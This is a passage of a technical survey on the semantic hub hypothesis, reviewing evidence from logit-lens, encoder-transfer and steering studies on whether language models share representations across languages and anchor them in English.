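# The semantic hub hypothesis: whether language models share one representation space across languages and modalities

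## What the hypothesis claims

The semantic hub hypothesis is that a large language model maps inputs with the same meaning to nearby internal states, whether they arrive as English, Chinese, program code, arithmetic, images or sound, and works on them in that shared space before producing its output. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) named the hypothesis and stated it formally in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They illustrate it with an unfinished Chinese sentence, 这篇论文太难, "This paper is so hard to". A model trained mostly on English text can finish the sentence with 写 ("write"). If the hypothesis is right, the model's internal state partway through the computation is closer to the English word "write" than to 写, although neither the input nor the output contains any English.

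The name comes from the hub-and-spoke model of the brain, in which regions that each handle one sense (the spokes) feed into one region that integrates meaning (the hub). In the analogy, a language model's early layers correspond to the spokes and its middle layers to the hub.

The main reason to expect a shared representation space is efficiency. Much common-sense and factual knowledge is the same in every language, and a model that stores it once "doesn't need to duplicate that knowledge across languages", as Zhaofeng Wu said in MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025).

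### Hidden states and the logit lens

A language model splits its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every position from the vectors at that position and the ones before it, and adds the update to that position's vector. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examines language models for signs that they use English internally. The smallest of these models, Llama-2-7B, has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

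Only after the last layer does the model turn a hidden state into a prediction. It multiplies the state *h* by the unembedding, a matrix *O* with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with *h*: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities:

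softmax(*O h*)

Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so one can also apply this formula to a state from a middle layer and see which token scores highest at that point. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described this method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* and called it the logit lens (a logit is a score before the softmax).

For example, suppose the row of *O* for "write" is (1, 1) and the row for 写 is (1, −1). The first coordinate represents the meaning the two words share, and the second represents the language. A middle-layer state of (2, 1) then gives "write" a score of 3 and 写 a score of 1. Softmax over these two words alone gives "write" a probability of 0.88. If later layers shift the state to (2, −1), the scores swap, and 写 has a probability of 0.88.

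As nostalgebraist pointed out, a real model could perform exactly the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then return nonsense. The lens tends to work because each layer adds a change to what is already there, which favours keeping one coordinate system throughout. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that it gave no plausible predictions on BLOOM, a multilingual model discussed below, or on GPT Neo. Even when the lens works, it reflects only part of a state. If the toy vectors had a third coordinate in which both words' rows were zero, the states (2, 1, 50) and (2, 1, 0) would give the same reading, even though later layers may well depend on the 50.

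### The formal statement

Wu and colleagues begin with a description that would fit any system able to continue a sequence. Each data type, such as Chinese text or images, has an encoding function *M* that maps the input into a semantic space. In that space, the system computes a representation of what could come next. A verbalising function *V* then maps this representation back into the data type, for example as words or code. In a language model, the early layers encode, the middle layers compute, and the last layers and the unembedding verbalise.

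Nothing in this forces Chinese and English to land in the same place. A model could set aside a disjoint region for each data type and process it there. What the hypothesis adds is an inequality. Let *w* be a sentence, *w′* its translation, and *u* an unrelated sentence in the same language as *w′*. Then

sim(*M*(*w*), *M*(*w′*)) > sim(*M*(*w*), *M*(*u*))

The inequality means that a sentence's representation is more similar to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence. The experiments use a middle-layer hidden state for *M*(*w*) and cosine similarity for sim. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose an English sentence has the state (4, 3), its Chinese translation (3, 4) and an unrelated Chinese sentence (4, −3). All three vectors have length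 5. The English sentence's similarity to its translation is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and its similarity to the unrelated sentence is (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28, so the inequality holds.

An absolute similarity such as 0.96 is hard to interpret in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose every hidden state in the model also has a large component unrelated to meaning, say a third coordinate of 20. The translation now scores 0.998, and the unrelated sentence scores 0.96, as the translation did before. The translation still scores higher than the unrelated sentence, which is what the inequality captures. In practice, Wu and colleagues subtract the average similarity of non-matching pairs at each layer and look at what remains.

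However, the inequality only compares similarities and sets no minimum gap, so a model could satisfy it by a tiny margin. A model can also satisfy it while a large part of every state remains specific to its language. This is because *w′* and *u* are both Chinese, so anything that all Chinese states have in common counts equally on both sides of the comparison. "One shared space" is therefore a stronger claim than the inequality supports, and the size of the gap matters as much as its sign.

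A further inequality applies when one language dominates the training data. Take a prefix in a non-dominant language, such as the Chinese sentence above, and compare its hidden state with the unembedding rows of two possible next words:

sim(*M*(这篇论文太难), "write") > sim(*M*(这篇论文太难), 写)

Here sim is the dot product. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the inequality is equivalent to comparing two logit-lens probabilities. In the toy example, the state (2, 1) satisfies the inequality and (2, −1) violates it. The hypothesis predicts that the English token scores higher in the middle layers and the input-language token scores higher at the end. For images and sound the comparison is often impossible, because many multimodal models have no vocabulary tokens for those data types, and so no equivalent of 写.

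The conference version of the paper (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines anchoring differently, as similarity between data types that is strong enough for one to read the dominant language off the state. Under this definition, anchoring is a strong form of sharing. It is more useful to treat it as a separate property, as the definition based on token vectors does.

### Three claims that can come apart

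The hypothesis bundles together three claims:

1. Sharing: inputs with the same meaning get similar internal states across data types.
2. Anchoring: the shared space lies closest to words of the dominant language.
3. Causal use: the model's output depends on the shared space.

The translation inequality expresses sharing, and the next-word inequality expresses anchoring. Neither measures whether the shared space causally affects the model's output. Testing that requires changing the hidden states and observing the output, so Wu and colleagues add interventions to rule out that the shared space is a "vestigial byproduct" of training.

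BLOOM seems to share representations across languages without anchoring them in one. Its training mixture is relatively balanced, and its middle layers give English and Chinese translations similar states, but Wu and colleagues found no clearly dominant language in those layers. The nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. The logit lens has a poor record on BLOOM, so it may have missed an anchor language. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner case in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained a small model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, so it had no dominant language to serve as an anchor. Its middle layers were still the most multilingual, as measured by how evenly the model's internal features respond across languages.

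A model could have anchoring without sharing. For example, its hidden state for the Chinese prefix could lie near "write" while its state for the English "This paper is so hard to" lies in an unrelated region. This model would pass the next-word inequality, which compares hidden states with word vectors and not with each other, but it would fail the translation inequality. The distinction can matter in real models even when the separation is less extreme. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, point out that a state can lie near one language's cluster yet decode as a word of another, and they found that probes based on position and probes based on decoding give systematically different results.

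Sharing and anchoring could both hold without affecting the output, if later layers use other directions in the hidden state. The geometry of a representation is a poor guide to its effect on the output. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined estimated language subspaces and found that a subspace's prominence does not predict how much behaviour changes when it is edited.

Shared representations can also affect a model's output without being anchored to English. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) averaged a concept's hidden states over several languages and inserted the average into a translation run. They found that the model then translated the concept better. The average does not belong to any one language, and its usefulness does not depend on English being the language closest to it.

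Causal use strictly requires some sharing, since the output can't depend on a shared space that does not exist. But an intervention needs only a narrow overlap to succeed. If English and Chinese states share only a single direction for "good versus bad", an English edit could still change the sentiment of Chinese output, while the translation inequality might fail on whole sentences. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence for broad sharing than it first appears.

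Papers often merge the claims. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) assumes at the outset that "the English latent space effectively serves as the shared semantic space". Harrasse and colleagues call the shared representation a "pivot language", even for training mixtures in which no language dominates.

### Rival pictures of the middle layers

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, distinguish three possibilities: a model operates in a space centred on its main training language, in a language-neutral space, or in a space that the input language determines. They argue for the first, with English at the centre. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) still treats the choice between an English-oriented space and one specific to no language as an open question in research on multilingual representations.

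If each language has its own subspace, the translation inequality should fail, or hold only weakly. Dumas and colleagues derive a sharper prediction from a related view, that the model always entangles a concept with its language. If so, averaging a concept's representations over languages would produce an incoherent mixture that the model could not use. Translation offers another test. To translate among 18 languages, a model with a common space needs only to read and write each one, while a model without a common space would need a separate mechanism for each of the 306 ordered pairs. If the space is shared, as *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) argues, translation quality should be predictable from the model's competence in each of the two languages, with no extra term for the pair.

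Another possibility is that the model translates its input into English, processes it there, and translates the result back. This is the literal reading of "thinking in English", with English as a pivot language. English words should then appear in the middle layers, and distinctions that English does not make could be lost. Schut and colleagues add a prediction about steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to push the output towards some topic. Vectors from any language should steer about equally well if the space is truly universal, whereas English vectors should work best if it is centred on English. They report that English vectors generally did work best.

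Wendler and colleagues prefer to explain their English readings by proposing that the model computes with concepts, which lie nearer to English words than to words in other languages. In the toy state (2, 1), most of the length lies along the coordinate that "write" and 写 share, but the smaller component towards English is enough to give "write" a reading of 0.88. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises the version that several groups now propose as three stages: the model maps the input language into a shared concept space, processes it there, and maps the result to the output language. The logit lens cannot distinguish this account from literal translation, because "write" would rank first in the middle layers under both. Distinguishing them requires evidence from interventions and from the parts of the state that the lens misses.

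The last rival concerns why the space has its shape. Sharing and anchoring may simply be products of training-data statistics, which is compatible with more than one of the pictures above. This is plausible for anchoring. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared English-centred Llama with models that had extensive Japanese training, and found that Japanese appeared in the middle layers of those models when they processed Japanese. Data can affect sharing too. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that switches between languages midway and found that this brought the states of parallel sentences closer together. In a more local version of this explanation, the relevant statistic is how often two particular languages occur together. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models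 route through shared intermediate tokens when the source and target rarely co-occur.

A language can apparently be central to what a model shares across languages because it resembles the others, and not only because the model saw a lot of it. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gave each language a "hub" score, using the word in a different sense from the hypothesis, for how well syntactic mechanisms transfer between it and other languages. Those scores correlated at 0.59, 0.85 and 0.75 with how typical a language's grammar is of the whole set, but at only 0.23, 0.72 and 0.20 with its amount of training data. However, the 0.72 is not small, and the study estimated training data from document counts in a public web corpus, which are a rough proxy.

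## Shared representations in multilingual encoders before large language models

The claim that language models share representations across languages is several years older than the semantic hub hypothesis. It goes back to multilingual BERT, a 2018 Google model that turned out to transfer skills from one language to another, although its training didn't explicitly reward this.

BERT is an encoder, which turns a text into hidden states but does not write a continuation. Each position draws on the words on both sides of it. During training, about 15% of the tokens are hidden, and the model predicts them from the rest. Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, has 12 layers and was trained this way on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, with one shared vocabulary of word pieces. The training data contained no translation pairs or language labels, so mBERT could in principle have learned entirely separate representations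 for each language.

### Transfer without translations

The main evidence that multilingual encoders share representations across languages is zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. Researchers add a small output layer to the encoder, train the model on a task in one language, usually English, and test it in another language without further training. If the output layer was trained only on English states, it can label Hindi words correctly only if Hindi states resemble English ones in the directions that matter for the task.

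Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, tested whether a model tuned for part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on) in one language could tag another. A model tuned only on Urdu tagged Hindi with 91% accuracy, though the two share almost no word pieces because Urdu uses the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. However, everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are largely the same language, which makes transfer between them easier. A model tuned on English tagged Bulgarian with 87% accuracy but Japanese with only 49%.

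*Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) extended the test to five tasks and 39 languages. One task, XNLI, asks whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The test items are the same in all 15 languages, so the scores are comparable, and guessing gives 33%. After tuning on English, mBERT scored 82.1% in English, 74.3% in Spanish and 50.4% in Swahili. Not all of the Swahili shortfall is a failure of sharing, however. Tuning mBERT on training data machine-translated into Swahili removed the need for transfer, but raised the score only to 65.3%, leaving about half of the 32-point gap to English.

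Transfer was much weaker in dependency parsing, where the model links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. A parser tuned on English got 15.7% of Japanese links and their labels right, compared with 87.4% for one tuned on Japanese. Later encoders improved on mBERT, but the overall pattern of transfer stayed similar. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) introduced XLM-R, which beat mBERT by 2.4 points on average when transferring name recognition from English.

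Word order explains some of the weak cases. Pires and colleagues grouped languages by whether the verb comes before the object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. Taggers tuned on a verb-before-object language averaged 82% on other languages of that kind and 67% on the rest. But taggers tuned on an object-before-verb language averaged 64% on both groups. The object-before-verb group includes Basque, Japanese and Telugu, so a shared word order is evidently not enough to improve transfer when languages differ in most other ways.

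### Removing one ingredient at a time

Pires and colleagues suggested that shared word pieces bring the representations of different languages together. Numbers, web addresses and many names look the same across languages, so each has a single vector, and these vectors might pull those of the surrounding words into a common region. Wu and Dredze's results seemed to fit this explanation. In four of their five tasks, transfer correlated at more than 0.5 with the share of a language's word pieces that also occurred in the English training data. But languages that share word pieces with English also tend to share its grammar, so the correlation can't show whether the word pieces or the grammar accounts for the transfer.

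K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested whether transfer depends on shared vocabulary by inventing a language. They shifted every character of English Wikipedia by a fixed amount in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. The result, "Fake-English", keeps the grammar, word frequencies and meanings of English but shares no word pieces with any real language. They trained BERT models on two languages at a time and compared transfer from English with transfer from Fake-English. Shared vocabulary helped a little, but transfer didn't depend on it. With Fake-English in place of English, XNLI accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.9% for Spanish, from 60.1% to 59.6% for Hindi and from 66.4% to 65.7% for Russian.

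Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, found the same and went on to take apart the network itself. Their encoders had eight layers, and they gave each language its own private copy of some of them. These are the XNLI accuracies, in percent, after tuning on English:

| What English and the other language have in common | French | Russian | Chinese |
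|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and all layers | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| All layers, no vocabulary | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| Vocabulary and layers 4–8 | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| Vocabulary and layers 7–8 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| Layers 7–8 only | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 |

Using separate copies of the first three layers lowers performance fairly little, but extending this to the first six lowers it a great deal. Wu, Conneau and colleagues describe the last row as a drop to random performance. That is a fair description of the Russian and Chinese results, but French stays 18 points above chance.

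Experiments with BERTs trained separately on single languages, with no shared parameters, partly explain why five shared layers are enough. The researchers looked for an orthogonal matrix *W* that would map one model's states *X* onto another's states *Y*, choosing the *W* that minimizes ‖*WX* − *Y*‖ over known translation pairs. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect a set of vectors but not stretch or bend it, so this can work only if the two sets of states already have nearly the same shape. The mapping worked well enough to find translations of new sentences and to transfer tasks between the models, though mostly less well than joint training. Without it, there is no reason to expect these models to pass the translation inequality, because each has its own arbitrary coordinates. On this account, the shared layers only have to give similar shapes the same orientation.

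Transfer between languages doesn't even require joint training. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, trained a BERT on English alone, froze its layers, and learned only new token vectors for a second language, using the same fill-in-the-blank exercise. They then tuned the layers on an English task and swapped in the new token vectors for testing. Accuracy on XNLI averaged 67.8%, and 70.0% after two refinements, against 71.1% for the best jointly trained models. So layers trained on English alone contain much that is useful for other languages. But the procedure forces the new token vectors to fit those layers, so the result doesn't show whether a jointly trained model would centre its representations on English.

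Depth matters more than most other features of the architecture. K and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the total parameters between 133 and 139 million. After fine-tuning on Fake-English, a one-layer model scored 45.0% on Russian, a 12-layer model 65.7% and a 24-layer model 67.6%. The drop from Fake-English to Russian shrank from 21.6 points to 11.3, so depth improved transfer as well as general ability. Adding parameters helped only up to a point. A 12-layer model with 4 million parameters scored 46.6% on Russian, but doubling the standard size brought no gain.

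An encoder can also be too large to develop a shared space. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, trained very small encoders on the New Testament in English and Fake-English. They scored each encoder from 0 to 1 on how often the nearest state in the other language belonged to the right translation, for words and for sentences. The standard version scored 0.70. Giving each language its own position vectors, which encode where a token stands in the sentence, lowered this to 0.30. With the same change, a model of ordinary BERT size, far larger than 17,000 sentences require, scored 0.01. This supports the efficiency argument for a shared space, since a model with spare capacity has less need to reuse the same representations across languages. It is also compatible with the results of K and colleagues, who trained on about a gigabyte of text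 for most languages, if the effect depends on model size relative to the amount of training data.

Dufter and Schütze's most striking result came from reversing the word order of every Fake-English sentence. The score fell from 0.70 to 0.01, although the model predicted hidden words about as well as before. The effect was milder when K and colleagues scrambled word order at random. XNLI accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% for Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% for Hindi, perhaps because scrambling makes position uninformative, whereas reversal makes it informative in contradictory ways. No two real languages have exactly opposite word orders, so the reversal result exaggerates the problem, but it is consistent with the poor transfer to Japanese.

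Similar subject matter seems to be less important. When Wu, Conneau and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with general web text in the second language, XNLI accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on average. In the New Testament experiments, giving the two languages different halves of the text cut the score to 0.25, but this may be because the corpus was tiny.

Shared representations required common upper layers and some structural similarity between the languages, above all in word order. Even with both, sharing was only partial. K and colleagues tested their Fake-English and Spanish model on XNLI items with one sentence in each language. The model scored 78.5% when both sentences were in Fake-English and 70.9% when both were in Spanish, but only 57.9% or 61.1% on mixed pairs, depending on which language came first. If the internal states of translations were interchangeable, the mixed scores should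 have fallen between the other two. K and colleagues suggest that the model may rely partly on matching words and phrases between the sentences, which is harder across languages.

### A shared part and a language offset

Wu and Dredze also trained a simple classifier to identify a text's language from mBERT's hidden states. It chose among 99 languages with about 96% accuracy at every layer they tested. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model discards information about language and keeps only meaning.

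It can be compatible with transfer if each state is the sum of a meaning part and a constant offset for its language. For example, English "water" might have the state (5, 1) and "fire" (1, 1), while German "Wasser" has (5, 7) and "Feuer" (1, 7). "Water" is closer to "fire", at a distance of 4, than to its own translation, at a distance of 6. The average English state is (3, 1) and the average German state is (3, 7), so subtracting each language's average leaves (2, 0) for both words for water and (−2, 0) for both words for fire. The translation inequality, which compares "water" only with German words, holds even before the subtraction.

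Pires and colleagues tested whether adding a single vector to mBERT's representation of an English sentence could bring it close to that of its German translation. Using 5,000 pairs of translated sentences, they averaged the difference between each German sentence's representation and its English counterpart's, added this average to every English representation, and looked for the nearest German sentence. It was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, likewise found that subtracting each language's average representation makes mBERT's representations more language-neutral.

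Translations were matched less accurately again in the last few layers. Pires and colleagues suggest that the model needs more language-specific information there to fill in the missing word. In *First Align, Then Predict*, Muller and colleagues (2021) reset blocks of mBERT's layers to random values before tuning the model on a task. Resetting lower layers damaged transfer, while resetting upper layers did little harm. They concluded that the lower layers align the languages and the upper layers make predictions from the aligned states. This fits well with Wu and Dredze's finding that transfer generally improves when the lower layers stay frozen during tuning.

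The additive picture has since had a much broader test. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, examined the encoder of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, in a version with 600 million parameters. The test words came from the Swadesh list, a set of basic concepts such as "water" and "night" that languages rarely borrow from one another. With 101 concepts in 135 languages, there were 13,635 states to explain. Mathewson split each one into four terms:

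state = overall mean + concept part + language offset + remainder

For words presented on their own, the concept part accounted for 44.7% of the variance, the language offset for 25.7% and the remainder for 29.6%. Mathewson then divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between words for the same concept in different languages. This ratio was initially 1.15, only slightly above the 1.01 produced by randomly reassigning the concept labels. Subtracting each language's average raised it to 2.46. Limiting the same-concept comparison to languages with different scripts raised it to 2.60, so similar spelling can't be the reason.

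The study also placed each word in an English sentence, "I saw a … near the river." The language offset then shrank to 3.8% of the variance, and the concept part grew to 64.4%. But the English context affects every word's state and makes the languages more alike, so the isolated words are a fairer test of sharing. For isolated words, the additive model is useful but incomplete. The remainder, which covers whatever is particular to one concept in one language, is larger than the language offset.

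In the English sentence, the average similarity between words for the same concept rose from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.86 in the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 in the twelfth. Mathewson also cites work by Chang and colleagues (2022) on XLM-R, in which language identity occupied a small set of directions and removing them improved the match between translations. The offsets in NLLB-200 also vary along far fewer directions than the concepts do. But NLLB-200 was trained on translations, which directly rewarded a common representation, so it is weaker evidence than mBERT that such a space arises without that reward.

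### From encoders to text generators

It is reasonable to expect several of these findings to hold in models that generate text, because those models also pass every language through the same layers. Their representations may consist of a shared part plus an offset for each language, and may match best across languages somewhere before the last layer.

Choosing an output language is a separate problem, which mBERT does not face when it fills a gap in a German sentence, because the surrounding words already show that the answer should be German. A text-generating model may have to read German and answer in French, so it must turn a representation of the meaning into words in a language the input did not use. NLLB-200 does this in its decoder, which writes the translation, but Mathewson studied only the encoder.

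Transfer shows that a fine-tuned model can use what the languages have in common, but it too does not establish that mBERT relied on the same information for its original task of predicting masked words.

None of these studies tests anchoring, because none measures whether a state lies closer to an English word than to a word of the input language. English is prominent in them mainly because most labelled training data is in English. When Pires and colleagues tried several source languages for part-of-speech tagging, English was not always the best. Accuracy on Spanish was 91% after tuning on Italian and 86% after tuning on English. Accuracy on Italian was 94% after tuning on Spanish and 92% after tuning on English.

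## Reading the middle layers: similar translations and English words

The encoder studies did not test anchoring. Wendler and colleagues tested it in 2024 on Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training data, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. The Chinese portion was still 2.6 billion tokens out of two trillion, and the models can handle simple tasks in Chinese. The study covered three model sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively.

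### From "fleur" to 花

The logit lens returns tokens, and many tokens belong to no particular language. "An", for instance, is a word in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that have one obvious next word, in a language that is beyond doubt. They used three kinds:

- Translation: the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, in the form Français: "neige" - 中文: "雪" (both mean "snow", and 中文 means "Chinese"). It then gives a fifth French word and breaks off where the Chinese translation should start. Other versions start from German or Russian.
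- Repetition: the format is the same, but the model only has to copy a Chinese word.
- Cloze: after two solved examples, the model fills the gap in a Chinese sentence such as "A '___' is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens."

Chinese suits this test because many of its words are single tokens. For the repetition and cloze prompts, the researchers used 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the last position of the prompt and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent.

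In the main example, the fifth French word is "fleur" and the correct Chinese translation is 花 ("flower"). Llama-2-7B ranks 花 first after its last layer, but in the middle layers the top token is "flower", although the prompt contains no English. On average across all the translation prompts, neither the English nor the Chinese word has noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rises sharply around the middle and declines again. The Chinese word's probability grows slowly, overtakes the English word's, and rises steeply over the last five layers. The word in the source language, such as "fleur", stays at zero probability throughout, so the middle layers don't simply favour any language that could express the idea.

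All three model sizes showed this pattern on the translation and cloze prompts, and so did Mistral-7B, a model from another company. Tests with German, French and Russian as the output language gave the same order, with English first and the output language last.

The exception was repetition in Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose as fast as that of the English word or even faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect that this is due to tokenisation. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian, so Llama-2 may rely on English more when it has no token for the whole word. But Estonian doesn't fit this explanation well. Only one of the 99 Estonian test words was a single token, yet Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers when Llama-2-7B had to copy a word. Copying may rely less on English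 because the answer is already in the prompt. Tokenisation can't account for the main result, because English led in the translation and cloze tasks even when the Chinese answer was a single token.

### Why Wendler and colleagues don't call it translation

It is tempting to conclude that Llama-2 translates "fleur" into English and then translates "flower" into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues base their alternative, that the model computes with concepts, on how much of each hidden state the logit lens can read at all. They measure this with a quantity they call token energy. For a hidden state *h*, its square is

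*E*(*h*)² = (average of cos²(*h*, *t*) over all tokens *t*) / (average of cos²(*t*, *t′*) over all pairs of tokens)

where *t* and *t′* stand for rows of the unembedding. The energy is low when most of *h* points in directions that barely affect any token's score.

If we add a third coordinate that affects neither word's score to the toy example from the first section, the state (2, 1, 0) has an energy of 100% and (2, 1, 11) has an energy of 20%, but the lens gives the same reading for both. In the real model, the token vectors span the whole space, so every direction has some effect on the lens's scores, but the vectors are spread very unevenly across the space.

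When the 70B model translates into Chinese, the measurements fall into three phases. Entropy measures how uncertain the lens's next-token prediction is. An entropy of 14 bits corresponds to a choice among about 16,000 equally likely tokens, and 1 to 2 bits to a choice among two to four.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language | Proposed space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none | input |
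| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English | concept |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese | output |

In Wendler and colleagues' account, the first phase assembles tokens into words and larger units of meaning. In the second, the state represents a concept, the context and the target language. They think the concept is close to its English word because of the amount of English in the training data. The last phase turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards what it no longer needs, which raises the energy. On this account, English is a pivot only "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

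The flat energy in the second phase is good evidence against the simplest version of the translation story, in which the state at layer 60 is little more than the vector for "flower". It is weaker evidence that the rest of the state consists of concepts. Energy reaches only 30% in the final layers, where the model is certainly producing a particular Chinese word, so a state can encode a word and still have low energy. The model might compute the English word in the middle layers and carry a lot of other information alongside it. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they understand little about how the concept space is structured.

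### Whole sentences and ordinary text

Wendler and colleagues' prompts resemble vocabulary drills more than normal language use, and they test anchoring more directly than sharing. Wu and colleagues ran one test of each claim on natural text.

To test whether English and Chinese share a representation space, "The Semantic Hub Hypothesis" compares models' hidden states at the last token of 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. It first adds "This represents" to the end of each English sentence and the Chinese equivalent to the end of each translation, because a model trained mostly on English tends to switch to English after a complete Chinese sentence, and its hidden state at the full stop would partly reflect that switch. In Llama-2, Llama-3, the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2 and the more balanced BLOOM, the hidden states were more similar for translations than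 for mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

This test depends heavily on subtracting the average similarity of mismatched sentences. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) plotted the raw cosine similarity of Finnish sentences and their English translations. It rose between layers 4 and 6, stayed high through the middle layers and dropped sharply after layer 22. Finnish sentences paired with random English ones followed the same pattern, so this pattern alone is not evidence of a semantic hub. The study found better evidence of sharing with a measure that finds combinations of dimensions that vary together across the two languages. This measure rose to about 0.7 in the early middle layers and stayed near that level until layer 22.

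A similar correction is to subtract the average state before computing the cosine. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) did this for English and Korean versions of the same question, using the state at the marker that opens the model's reasoning. Similarity again rose in the middle layers of all the models compared.

Even a corrected similarity doesn't show what the two states have in common. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compared states at the end of partial reasoning traces and found that those in widely used languages were closest to the English ones. It warned that this could reflect "shared correct answers" rather than English-centred reasoning. The same ambiguity applies to the sentence test. A model uses its state at the last position to predict the next word, and a sentence and its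 translation, both followed by "This represents", would be continued in much the same way. The test therefore doesn't separate the meaning of the input from what the model is about to write. This is not an objection to the semantic hub hypothesis, which places representations of possible continuations in the shared space.

To test anchoring, Wu and colleagues gave 1,000 unfinished passages from Chinese Wikipedia to Llama-3 and compared the logit-lens probability of the actual next Chinese token with that of its English translation. Nothing in the task called for English. In the early layers, neither token was more probable than chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English token was much more probable than the Chinese one, which overtook it only at the very end.

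The test used only positions where the next token was a complete Chinese word with an entry in a Chinese–English dictionary. In the paper's example, 今天是开心的一天 ("Today is a happy day"), only 今天 ("today") qualifies. This filter favours words with a neat English equivalent, which may strengthen the effect. But a dictionary translation will sometimes be wrong in context, and the test then misses any English word the state is actually close to.

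A second measurement avoids the dictionary. Wu and colleagues estimated how strongly each token in the vocabulary indicates each language, from how common it is in web text in that language. If a token is three times as common in English as in Chinese, and these are the only two candidates, it counts as 75% English. They then weighted these values by the logit-lens probabilities:

*p*(language | *h*) ∝ Σ *p*(language | token) × *p*(token | *h*)

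On 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, English dominated the middle layers of the Llama models when they processed Chinese, and Chinese dominated only the last layers. The measurement gives all languages equal weight beforehand, which if anything understates the role of English. In Baichuan-2, the roles of the two languages were reversed. However, Bayazit and colleagues found that estimates of this kind depend heavily on the probe.

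The English phase also appears in models newer than the early Llama models. *OpenSeal* (2026), a project to build a language model for Southeast Asia, repeated the Chinese cloze test on two such 7B models. In both, English was clearly ahead at layer 24, and Chinese took over in deeper layers.

### Content words and function words

The words in these tests are mostly nouns, or at least words with a dictionary equivalent. Words like "the", "of" and "and" seem to behave differently. Schut and colleagues examined them by having models write freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin.

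Llama-3.1-70B continued the French prompt "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat was sailing gently on the") with a description of the calm water of the lake and then the sun. The logit lens showed English words for the nouns "eau" ("water"), "lac" ("lake") and "soleil" ("sun") in the middle layers before the French words appeared, but it showed none for the grammatical words "du" and "le". In a Dutch example, the verb "kweken" ("grow") had an English precursor but "en" ("and") did not. The word "growing" appeared several positions before the model wrote "kweken", which suggests that the model had partly prepared the verb in advance.

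To measure this, Schut and colleagues had each of four models write 720 sentences. For every word, they collected the English words that the lens returned across the layers and asked GPT-4o to pick the one closest in meaning and grade it from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation) counted as "routing through English". These are the results for Mandarin, along with the average number of tokens per Mandarin word in the study's word list:

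| Model | Officially supported languages | Words routed through English | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% | 1.47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% | 1.80 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 3.52 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% | 1.41 |
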